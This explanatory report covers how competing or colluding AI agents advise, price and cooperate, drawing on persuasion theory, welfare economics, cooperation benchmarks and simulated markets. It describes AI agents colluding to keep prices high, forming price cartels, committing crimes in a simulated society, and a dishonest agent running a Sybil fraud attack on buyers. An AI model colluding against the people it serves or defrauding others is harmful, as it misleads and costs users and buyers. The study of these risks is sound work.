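The next example is this report's own. Suppose the proposals are to buy from a new vendor, whose AI agent gains 1 from each approval. The manager's current supplier has an AI agent that loses 0.5 from each approval. Both agents can investigate any proposal at no cost. They choose what to investigate but must honestly report what they find.

The plan that worked for a single adviser was to recommend a pool of 60 proposals, half of them good. The supplier's agent can ruin this plan by proving that one of the 60 is good. The manager then approves that one but rejects the other 59, because only 29 of them (49%) are good. The vendor's agent can respond by proving that one of the 59 is bad. That leaves 29 good proposals out of 58, exactly half, so the manager approves all 58. The supplier's agent then proves that another one is good, and so on.

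As long as the manager is unsure about any proposals, one of the two agents gains by revealing more, and neither can undo what the other has revealed. The agents stop only when the manager knows the quality of every proposal. The manager then correctly approves 30 of the 100 proposals and correctly rejects the other 70.

Now suppose the agents share their gains, perhaps because the vendor pays the supplier or one company owns both. Each approval earns the vendor 1 and costs the supplier 0.5, a joint gain of 0.5, so they want as many approvals as possible and go back to the pool of 60.

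| Per 100 proposals | No advice | Agents act separately | Agents share gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Vendor's payoff | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Supplier's payoff | 0 | −15 | −30 |

The payoffs in the last column exclude any payment between the vendor and the supplier. If the vendor pays the supplier between 15 and 30, both are better off than when they act separately. Without a payment or a common owner, they would have nothing to agree on, because every additional approval helps one and hurts the other.

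Approvals double, but welfare, measured as the number of right decisions, falls from 100 to 70. Welfare still falls, from 115 to 100, if it includes the agents' own payoffs.

### When competition reveals more, and when it doesn't

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, give a quick way to find the outcome of such contests. A belief can occur in equilibrium only if no adviser would gain by revealing more to someone who holds it. In the example, the vendor's agent has no reason to reveal more if the manager thinks a proposal is 0% likely to be good, or at least 50% likely. The supplier's agent has no reason to reveal more if the manager's belief is below 50% or exactly 100%. Only 0% and 100% meet both conditions, so the manager learns the truth. The judge in the original courtroom example likewise learns the truth about every defendant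 when a defence lawyer joins the prosecutor.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives the general result. Competition between advisers can increase or decrease the information that people receive, depending on what each adviser is able to reveal. Competing advisers are certain to be no less informative than colluding ones, whatever their preferences, only when each adviser can bring about any more informative outcome by itself, no matter what the others reveal.

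This condition holds if investigating is free and every adviser can investigate whatever the others are investigating. It can fail if some advisers have exclusive access to certain facts, or if each can run only a noisy test that is independent of the others' tests. So the guarantee needs advisers with separate objectives, but statistically independent evidence can undermine it. In the example, the supplier's agent had to be able to examine the proposals that the vendor's agent recommended.

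The result also assumes that people can digest any amount of information without spending time or effort, so no adviser can drown out another. This assumption is hard to meet because AI agents can produce text far faster than anyone can read it.

Colluding and competing advisers may reveal different things, so "no less informative" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. In an example adapted from the 2016 paper, a manager cares a lot about whether a product is reliable and very little about which of two colours customers prefer. Two advisers with identical interests gain only if the manager judges reliability correctly and picks a neutral colour. The manager picks the neutral colour only when unsure what customers prefer.

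If both advisers reveal the preferred colour, neither can conceal it alone, and neither gains by adding information about reliability. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the manager's utility is 0.51. If the advisers had coordinated on revealing only reliability, the manager's utility would have been about 1.01, and the advisers would have been better off too.

Competition between advisers does little to reveal information where their interests coincide. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's advertising example, two firms' products are both good, both bad, or only the second firm's is good. Consumers always learn whether only the second firm's product is good, because the firms disagree about whether consumers should believe that. Otherwise, they may not learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because both firms want them to believe both are good.

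### Good advice from badly aligned advisers

The vendor's and supplier's agents give no weight to whether the manager is right, but most AI advisers will probably have mixed motives. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model favours better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug. None is a reliable adviser on its own, but each drug has only one manufacturer, so the biases cancel out when averaged across the models.

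Their central assumption generalises this. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of AI provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every a and y. The set of all weighted averages of the providers' utilities is their convex hull, so the condition says that the user's utility lies within ε of this set, apart from a constant. Nobody has to know the weights.

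The providers commit to how their models will behave, and users then decide how to use them. Collina and colleagues argue that this order fits current AI models because their weights are expensive to train and stay fixed after release, while users can learn from experience how each model responds. All utilities range from 0 to 1.

Their first theorem covers a user who consults every model. If a single perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user loses at most 2ε compared with having that model. The proof is short:

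1. Any provider could switch to giving perfect advice, and the user would then act in the same way whichever provider had switched.
2. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each one's utility is at least as high as it would be under perfect advice.
3. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore also at least as high.
4. That average is the user's own utility, give or take ε and a constant, so the user can't be doing much worse than with perfect advice.

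The second theorem requires only that an aligned model give close estimates of each action's value. But it also requires the user to report beliefs honestly during the conversation and to choose by a rule that makes better actions more likely but not certain. The user's information must also overlap with the models', so that having one makes the other less useful.

The resulting guarantee has extra error terms that shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. By this report's calculation, a user with two possible actions would need more than 10²² rounds of conversation before the formula guaranteed a loss below 0.3, even if ε were zero. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

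The third theorem covers a more practical case, in which the user tries all the models and then relies only on the best one, as a company might after a trial period. The loss is again at most 2ε, with no further assumptions about information. If the loss were larger, any provider could win the user over by offering perfect advice, and by the same averaging argument at least one of them would want to.

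The convex hull condition is sufficient but not necessary. The vendor's and supplier's payoffs depend only on approvals, so no weighted average of them depends on whether a proposal is good. Competition between the two agents still reveals everything, even though the smallest possible ε is 0.5 and the theorems give no guarantee.

#### Evidence for the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of models can match a user better than any single model. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios in the role of the user. It then rated them again under 100 rephrased versions of its instructions, to represent imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. In a similar test against people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% when the weights had to sum to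 1 and 75% without that restriction. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model.

The moral test is less convincing than the film and survey tests because the same model played both the user and the providers, so any bias in the model would not show up as an error. All of these tests measured average errors, but the theorems need ε to be small for every action and every state. A combination with a low average error may still be badly wrong in a few cases.

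To check the theorems' conclusion, the researchers computed equilibria for three small payoff tables with up to six providers. The user's utility never fell below the guaranteed level, though it sometimes equalled it, and in most cases moving from one provider to two improved it significantly. These calculations assume that providers behave as they do in the theory, so they are not evidence about real AI companies.

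#### Users who want different things

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. If providers can tailor their models to each person, competition protects every user as long as a version of the convex hull condition holds for each user separately.

If each provider must offer one model to everybody, the same condition allows equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful. A provider that dislikes what some users would do with information may withhold it, even if it would help all of them. Given some further assumptions, a stricter condition restores the guarantee: some providers' utilities must be weighted sums of the users' utilities. In the survey data, errors in meeting the stricter condition were about 40% larger.

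A new user with unusual preferences can eliminate existing users' guarantees if everybody gets the same model, but doesn't affect those guarantees if each user gets a personalised one.

### Where independence enters

#### Biases that point the same way

Collina and colleagues suggest that the convex hull condition could arise by itself if every company tries to build what the user wants and the companies' errors are independent and average zero. With enough companies, the errors cancel. For two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 companies for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1, and an ε of 0.1 still permits a loss of 0.2.

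Language models' errors are correlated, however, and adding providers doesn't remove an error they all share. If every provider gains an extra 0.2 when the user approves something, so does every weighted average of providers. The constant c can at best divide this error equally, leaving 0.1 when the user approves and 0.1 when the user rejects, so ε can't fall below 0.1 however many providers there are.

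The film test shows a sign of this problem. If the 100 versions' errors had been independent and averaged zero, the simple average of their predicted ratings would have been very accurate. Instead, it was less accurate than the best single version. The weighted combination succeeded because it could give more weight to versions whose errors happened to offset each other.

Competition between agents can be useless when they share a bias, even if they have no agreement. If an agent that gains 0.5 from each approval replaces the supplier's agent, neither agent has a reason to break up the pool of 60. The outcome with 60 approvals and 70 right decisions is then an equilibrium, even though the agents act separately. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, because an agent that goes silent hides nothing while the other reveals everything. But both agents prefer the pool, so it seems the more likely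 outcome.

#### Advisers who ignore each other

Competition works in these models because each adviser responds to what the others reveal. Collina and colleagues use a courtroom example to show what happens when advisers don't respond to each other. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's utility is 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. This utility equals the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's utilities, so the convex hull condition holds.

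Each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without further information convicts everybody. The defence lawyer mixes half of the guilty defendants with all the innocent ones, and the judge, who acquits when the chances are even, acquits the whole group. The judge's average utility is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. The judge would also get 5/3 by convicting everybody without hearing from either lawyer, so their combined advice doesn't improve the judge's average utility.

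Advisers that ignore one another's behaviour resemble pricing algorithms that overcharge because they learn as if they had no rivals. To protect the person who approves, advisers must pursue separate objectives and take one another's behaviour into account.

#### Joint action, harmful and harmless

The proofs cover only what one provider could gain by changing its behaviour alone. The theorems' guarantees therefore don't apply when providers choose their behaviour together, even if the convex hull condition holds exactly.

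For example, suppose the vendor's and supplier's agents each also gain 0.2 whenever the manager makes the right decision, perhaps because bad purchases damage their reputations. If the vendor's agent has a weight of 1/3 and the supplier's 2/3, their interests in approval cancel, leaving only their interest in right decisions. This is the manager's own objective on a smaller scale, and the scale doesn't affect the theorem, so the agents still reveal everything when they act separately.

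If they act jointly, they maximise the sum of their payoffs. Together they gain 0.4 from every right decision, and each approval adds the vendor's gain minus the supplier's loss. This table, also this report's own calculation, shows the result for different supplier losses.

| Supplier's loss per approval | Joint gain per approval, apart from right decisions | Approvals per 100 | Right decisions per 100 |
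|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 70 |

When the supplier loses 1 per approval, the two biases cancel if they are weighted equally. The agents' joint objective is then the same as the manager's, so collusion is harmless. It is also harmless when the biases nearly cancel, because the agents would gain 0.2 from getting a bad proposal approved but lose the 0.4 they get from a right decision.

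When the supplier loses 0.5, the gain from approving a bad proposal exceeds that loss, and the agents return to the pool of 60. When the supplier loses 1.5, they jointly prefer to prevent approvals, so they reveal nothing and the manager rejects even the good proposals. Harmful collusion between advisers can therefore double the approval rate or reduce it to zero, and in both cases the manager is right only as often as with no advice.

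## When independent action serves people best and when coordination does

The manager who listened to the vendor's and supplier's agents had nothing to gain from the two agents acting jointly, because they already revealed everything when they acted separately. Economics has two general theorems about when separate action is good for people, and coordination can help when the theorems' conditions don't hold.

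### What the welfare theorems promise

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. A competitive market reaches such an outcome if everybody takes prices as given and supply equals demand for every good (the first welfare theorem). Under some further assumptions, a society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade (the second welfare theorem).

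Prices make this possible without any agreement. If a loaf of bread costs twice as much as a pint of milk, people adjust what they buy until one more loaf is worth two pints to them. Once everyone who buys both goods values them at that same rate, no swap of bread for milk could benefit both sides.

Pareto efficiency doesn't imply fairness. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping anybody else would make the owner worse off. The first welfare theorem fails if people's actions have side effects that nobody pays for, such as noise or pollution.

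Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider what happens to these results when AI agents shop for people. Agents that can easily search and compare prices should bring real markets closer to those the theorems describe. But they know their owners' preferences imperfectly, so people may get things they didn't quite want. Prices still reflect what people want if each buyer has little effect on them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero, but not if the mistakes add up.

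Suppose 10,000 agents buy coffee, and the error in each agent's order has a standard deviation of one bag. If the errors are independent, the average error has a standard deviation of only 0.01 bags, which hardly affects the price. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, that standard deviation rises to 0.32 bags, and growers may respond to a rise in demand that doesn't reflect what coffee drinkers want.

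Having many buyers doesn't guarantee price-taking. If one AI model shops for most of them, its developer can move prices by changing how it ranks products. Some distortions of this kind may help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite an economic model in which AI agents depart from their owners' preferences, and this lowers prices enough to outweigh the harm from the agents' mistakes.

In a much bleaker model by Ely and Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than normal ones, and market participants can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is an extreme theoretical case, but it shows that the first welfare theorem can fail completely when AI is part of production.

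### Two parts of one product

Coordination on prices can help buyers when firms sell complements, products that people use together. Suppose a delivery company needs a digital map and a traffic feed, and neither is any use without the other. A different AI agent prices each part. The parts cost nothing to supply, and sales of the pair are 1 − p₁ − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices.

If the agents set prices separately, the map's agent chooses p₁ to maximise its own profit, p₁(1 − p₁ − p₂), so its best price is (1 − p₂)/2. The traffic feed's best price is likewise (1 − p₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each price is 1/3, for a total of 2/3. If the agents instead maximise their combined profit, they choose a total price of 1/2.

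| | Separate pricing | Joint pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Pairs sold | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Sellers' combined profit | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.056 | 0.125 |

Joint pricing benefits both sellers and more than doubles buyers' surplus. When one agent cuts its price, some new customers buy both parts, so the other seller gains too. An agent that acts alone ignores this gain and keeps its price too high. The problem gets worse with more parts. With five parts from five sellers, agents pricing separately charge 5/6 in total, while the best joint price is still 1/2.

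With substitutes, such as two similar hotels, a price cut takes customers away from the other seller. An agent that acts alone ignores this loss, which keeps prices down. A single pair of formulas covers both cases. If each seller's sales are

a − b × (its own price) + d × (the other's price),

separate agents each charge a/(2b − d), and joint agents each charge a/(2(b − d)). The joint price is higher if d is positive, as it is for substitutes, and lower if d is negative, as it is for complements. For the two sellers in the bandit example, d is 0.6, and joint pricing doubles the price from 0.4 to 0.8. For the map and the traffic feed, d is −1, and joint pricing cuts the price of each part from 1/3 to 1/4.

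Joint pricing of complements is still worse for buyers than competition. If several firms offered interchangeable maps and several offered interchangeable traffic feeds, prices would fall towards cost, which is zero here, and buyers' surplus would approach 0.5. Coordination helps in the example because each part has only one supplier.

### Conventions

Sometimes it matters more that agents make the same choice than which choice they make. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe two firms whose negotiating agents can exchange messages in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both use ordinary language, the first firm gains 5 and the second gains 3. If both use the structured format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. If they use different formats, each firm loses 2.

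In one equilibrium of this game, each firm chooses its format at random, with odds that favour the one it prefers. The formats then differ 51% of the time, and the firms' combined payoff averages 1.83 instead of 8. A mediator could instead toss one coin to pick the format and tell both firms the result. Each would then average 4, and neither could gain by ignoring the coin. The coin makes the firms' choices perfectly correlated, which helps them because they need to choose the same format, although it would defeat the purpose of a panel of judges.

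The mediator could also promise the first firm a bonus of 6 if it uses language and the second firm doesn't. Using language is then the first firm's best choice whatever the second does, so the second uses language too, and the mediator never has to pay. But this outcome favours the first firm, while the coin treats both firms equally.

### Congestion

AI agents can make congestion worse by making it easier to join a queue. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to greatly reduce transaction costs, the effort it takes people to find each other, negotiate and check that others keep their promises. They also warn that if applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers may receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person.

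Suppose 100 people want 50 similar jobs. If each applies for five, every employer reads 10 applications. If AI agents apply for all 50 jobs for everyone, every employer reads 100, and there are still only 50 jobs. Nobody wants to cut back alone, because that would only reduce their own chances. The agents could agree to each send fewer applications, but that agreement would have the same form as sellers agreeing to stay away from each other's customers.

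A fee can reduce congestion without an agreement among agents. Shahidi and colleagues describe how Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. If reading a job application costs an employer £2, a £2 fee would lead an agent to apply only where the chance of a job is worth at least that much. The agents would still act separately, but each would take account of the cost it imposes on the employer. However, a fee is hardest on people with little money.

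Central control of traffic doesn't always help. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites a traffic study in which planners who controlled most of the vehicles could not both satisfy each vehicle's own interests and withstand competition. Achieving the highest total welfare required decentralised competition.

### Bargaining over side effects

Lower transaction costs could also let people settle disputes that are now too small to be worth the trouble. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two AI assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user.

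The same idea applies to noise. Suppose a bakery would earn £30 from running its ovens on a Sunday night, and the noise would cost each of its 50 neighbours £1. If each neighbour paid the bakery 80p to stay quiet, the bakery would be £10 better off and each neighbour 20p better off. But if negotiating took £1 worth of each neighbour's time, the deal would cost more than it gained. AI agents that negotiated for 5p each would make the deal worthwhile.

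Agents that can negotiate easily may still fail to reach a deal. Each neighbour's agent could say that the noise doesn't bother its owner and leave the other 49 to pay. If enough agents did this, the offer would fall below £30 and the bakery would run its ovens.

Agents may also bargain too hard. A person often gets a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree. Hadfield and Koh note that people can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. If both sides choose stubborn agents, they may fail to reach deals that would have benefited both.

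### How well language models cooperate

The neighbours face a social dilemma, in which each does better by not contributing, but all do better if everyone contributes. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four such dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. They then added different arrangements that, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In the table, 0% means the players earned what they would if all defected, and 100% what they would if all cooperated.

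| Arrangement | Share of the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with detailed records that also cover their past partners | 23% |
| New partners, with records of their own past games | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The last two arrangements are easiest to understand in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

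A mediator makes the choice for any player who delegates to it. It could be set to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 by refusing. In the experiment, the models proposed contracts and mediators and voted on them.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. The players' share of the gains rose to at least 99% with repeated games, mediators or contracts, but fell to 2% with no arrangement. Users' pursuit of higher earnings therefore strengthened cooperation when the rules rewarded it. The detailed records seemed to work less well than the simple ones, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

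Cooperation isn't always worth its cost, and models don't always adjust when it isn't. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave each of six players 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached at least 120 units, an equal share of which was 20 per player, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all their savings with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

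When the risk is below 50%, the group does best by paying nothing. At a risk of 10%, for example, players who pay nothing keep 36 units on average, while those who meet the target through equal shares keep 20. The next table gives the results when all six players ran on the same model. The best possible payoff, averaged over all risk levels, was 25.5.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
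|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models paid even at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. Grok's groups always reached the target but kept paying long afterwards, so they had little left. Success rate alone would not distinguish them from Gemini's groups, which kept four times as much. The instructions were partly responsible for the payments at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, the average payment fell to 0.3 for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini, but Grok still paid 36.7.

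Mixing models exposed another weakness. Gemini's groups met the target exactly, while Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. At a risk of 90%, missing it by a single payment of 2 cuts a Gemini agent's expected payoff from 20 to 2. Groups of Claude or Grok agents did better with a Qwen agent because they paid more than their share.

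These were fairly inexpensive models in one game, so the results don't show how the strongest models would behave. But more capable models may not solve the problem by themselves. In *GovSim*, a test in which models share a renewable resource, most groups failed to preserve it, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

### The same tools can raise prices

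Tewolde and colleagues prove that their most successful arrangements can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. In a market, the players are the sellers, who all prefer high prices, so these arrangements could keep prices high.

The two sellers from the bandit example could use almost the same contract as the players in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they agree that a seller who undercuts the other pays it 0.15. If the rival charges 0.8, a seller now earns 0.09 by charging 0.4, down from 0.240, and 0.192 by charging 0.8. If the rival charges 0.4, a seller now earns 0.15 by charging 0.8, up from nothing, and 0.144 by charging 0.4. Both sellers therefore charge 0.8, whatever they expect the other to do.

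Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend caution in using their results. Courts would not normally enforce such a contract between competitors, but software that makes payments automatically might enforce it without a court. Sellers might not even need a contract. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a vendor could cause collusion "by the back door" if it sold rival firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together.

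### Who gets the gains

Even when coordination increases total welfare, some people may lose. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two firms that choose AI agents to negotiate a contract. The second firm can also buy a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. When the firms choose independently, both pick cheap models, the second buys the tool, and each ends up with 3.90. If a mediator bans the tool, total welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first firm's share rises to 4.62, but the second's falls slightly to 3.85. These totals exclude the loss to the tool's maker, which no longer has the second firm as a customer.

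Better agents can also take a larger share of the gains from trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without asking the employees to approve them. In parallel simulated markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and the same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer.

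People did not seem to notice when their agent got them worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. The participants were volunteers from one company, so the size of the gap between the models' deals may not carry over to other markets. But if people can't tell that their agent gets worse deals, they have no reason to replace it.

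One response is to give each person's agent the same budget. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which agents use a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The aim is for nobody to prefer what another person's agent obtained over what their own obtained. Equal budgets would stop rich users from outbidding everybody else, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully. People without an agent would need some other protection.

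### Separating helpful from harmful coordination

Price caps come closest to allowing only helpful price coordination. Rey and Tirole (2019), in *Price Caps as Welfare-Enhancing Coopetition*, study firms that agree on maximum prices but remain free to charge less. The sellers of the map and the traffic feed would agree on a cap of 1/4 each. If one charges 1/4, the other would like to charge 3/8, so the cap holds the price down and buyers get the full benefit of joint pricing.

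The same kind of agreement is harmless between the sellers in the bandit example. If they agree on a cap of 0.8, each still gains by undercutting the other, and in a single round their prices fall to 0.4, just as they would without a cap. An authority could therefore allow caps without first working out whether products are complements or substitutes. A merger would also solve the problem with complements, but it would end price competition between substitutes.

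Rey and Tirole prove this for a single round under very general assumptions about demand and costs, but they need more restrictive assumptions when firms compete repeatedly. AI pricing agents compete repeatedly, and some of them keep prices high without any agreement. A price cap does nothing to stop them, and it might give them an obvious price to settle on.

In markets that match people with jobs or places, a central program can coordinate while each agent acts for its own user. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could make more use of the deferred acceptance algorithm. In this algorithm, each applicant first proposes to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best proposals they have room for and reject the rest. Rejected applicants then propose to their next choice, and this repeats until nobody has another proposal to make.

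The matching algorithm leaves no applicant and employer who would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Applicants also can't gain by misreporting their preferences, so their agents don't need to know or predict what other agents will do. This guarantee doesn't extend to employers, who can sometimes gain by misreporting their own preferences. The algorithm needs long rankings, which people find tiring to produce but an AI agent could work out from a conversation.

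For other kinds of coordination, Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating outsiders as players and requiring that nobody end up worse off. Joint pricing of the map and the traffic feed passes this test, because both sellers and their buyers gain. The contract against undercutting fails it, because each seller gains 0.048 per round while the buyers of its product lose 0.12. The ban on the bargaining tool also fails unless the first firm compensates the second firm and the toolmaker. To apply the test, a mediator has to know what outsiders stand to lose, which colluding sellers have a strong incentive to hide.

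## What has been observed where AI agents meet

Sellers who collude have good reason to hide it, so evidence about AI agents in real markets is harder to get than simulation results. It was especially scarce in February 2025, when Hammond and colleagues surveyed the risks of AI agents interacting with each other. They noted that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare and often worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses, although some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle.

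Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like the driving models that blocked the ambulance. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as they would if each neighbour's agent left the others to pay the bakery. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. A simulation that assumes independent action rules out collusion. Its agents can still miscoordinate or come into conflict, and are arguably more likely to, because they can't make agreements.

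The survey also lists seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it can cause failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know things that others don't, so they can deceive or misjudge each other |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices between agents, favours undesirable behaviour |
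| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss gains they could have shared |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open up new kinds of attack |

Correlated failures among similar agents count as a network effect in this scheme.

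By early 2026, more than two million agents had registered on a single social network, and agents were paying for online services with real money. But the most detailed evidence still comes from simulations, where researchers can record every decision.

### Ten agents under shared laws

The startup Emergence AI ran five simulated societies of ten agents each (Angelo 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). Four used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools for communicating, voting and managing resources, and were subject to laws against theft, property destruction and deception. Each run was meant to last 15 days.

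| Model | Crimes | What happened | Agreement on proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | High levels of disorder | About 55% to 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All the agents died within four days | About 55% to 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | The run ended after seven days because the agents neglected their own survival | Not reported |
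| Mixture of models | Not reported | The most substantive debate | Lowest |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes in favour across 58 proposals and only about seven against, an approval rate of 98%. That rate can't establish that the agents coordinated, because two unconnected agents that each vote yes 98% of the time would agree on 96% of proposals (0.98² + 0.02²). To find out whether the Claude agents' votes depended on one another, a researcher would have to check whether the votes against fell on the same proposals. The approval rate also excludes agents that didn't vote, and on average fewer than six of the ten voted on a proposal.

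The mixed society disagreed most, which fits the idea that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. But the Gemini and Grok societies each consisted of copies of one model too, and they agreed much less than the Claude society, so shared weights don't guarantee agreement. Each model had only one run, so some of the differences may be luck. The results show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often a Grok society would die out.

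### Simulated marketplaces

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates two markets in which AI agents are the sellers. In the first, five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm paid 1 per unit and 2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers a day each compared a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

If the firms split the customers evenly, each would sell six units a day and break even at a price of about 1.33 (1 + 2/6), ignoring a tax on cash. The table shows the results of three runs per model in which customers compared three firms.

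| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms in *Agent Bazaar* undercut each other until they were selling below cost. After most had gone bankrupt, the survivor had a monopoly and charged more than three times the cost of the product. The firms could see only the last three days of their own history, which may have made it hard for them to learn that a price war is unprofitable. In the laboratory pricing experiments, by contrast, two agents often kept prices high from early on. Karten and colleagues also cite *Vending-Bench Arena*, a competition in which models ran vending machines and formed price cartels.

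Firms went bankrupt more often when customers compared more of them. Karten and colleagues instructed some firms to keep their price above cost whatever the others did. When customers saw only one firm, instructing three firms was enough to keep bankruptcies to 20% or less. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the instruction.

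In the stable markets, prices ranged from 1.45 to 2.69, or from 9% above the break-even price to about twice that price. Preventing a crash can therefore be expensive for buyers. Five real firms that agreed to give their agents the same instruction about minimum prices would look much like a cartel.

Karten and colleagues rate models with an "Economic Alignment Score", which combines stability, resistance to fraud, the survival of firms and profit. The score is useful for spotting crashes, but it is a poor measure of welfare because it leaves out the price buyers pay. Five firms that quietly fixed a high price would do well on stability, survival and profit. A small model trained on these markets scored 0.79, the highest of the 20 models tested, though its price in training settled near 2.00, about 50% above the break-even price.

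#### One agent behind many sellers

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* had 12 used-car sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest agent ran up to nine of the seller accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. It advertised poor cars as better ones and wrote in a different style for each account. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one advertised as "good" lost $25,000.

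Each account's reputation was based on its last ten votes from buyers. Once fewer than 30% of those votes were positive, the agent closed the account and opened another with a starting reputation of 80%.

Fraud took less than 5% of sales revenue with three dishonest accounts and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. That is low for an agent with three-quarters of the accounts, but buyers also became wary and cut their purchases from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers bore some of the cost.

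When nine of the 12 seller accounts were dishonest, a single decision-maker controlled all nine, so the market had only four decision-makers. Honest sellers had near-perfect reputations, while the dishonest accounts averaged 40% to 50%, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to check prices and reputations for suspicious patterns, the fraudulent share of revenue fell by about 30% in the market with six dishonest accounts.

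Because the dishonest agent was part of the design, the experiment measures how well buyers resist such an attack but can't show how often an agent would start one.

#### Buyers that take the first offer

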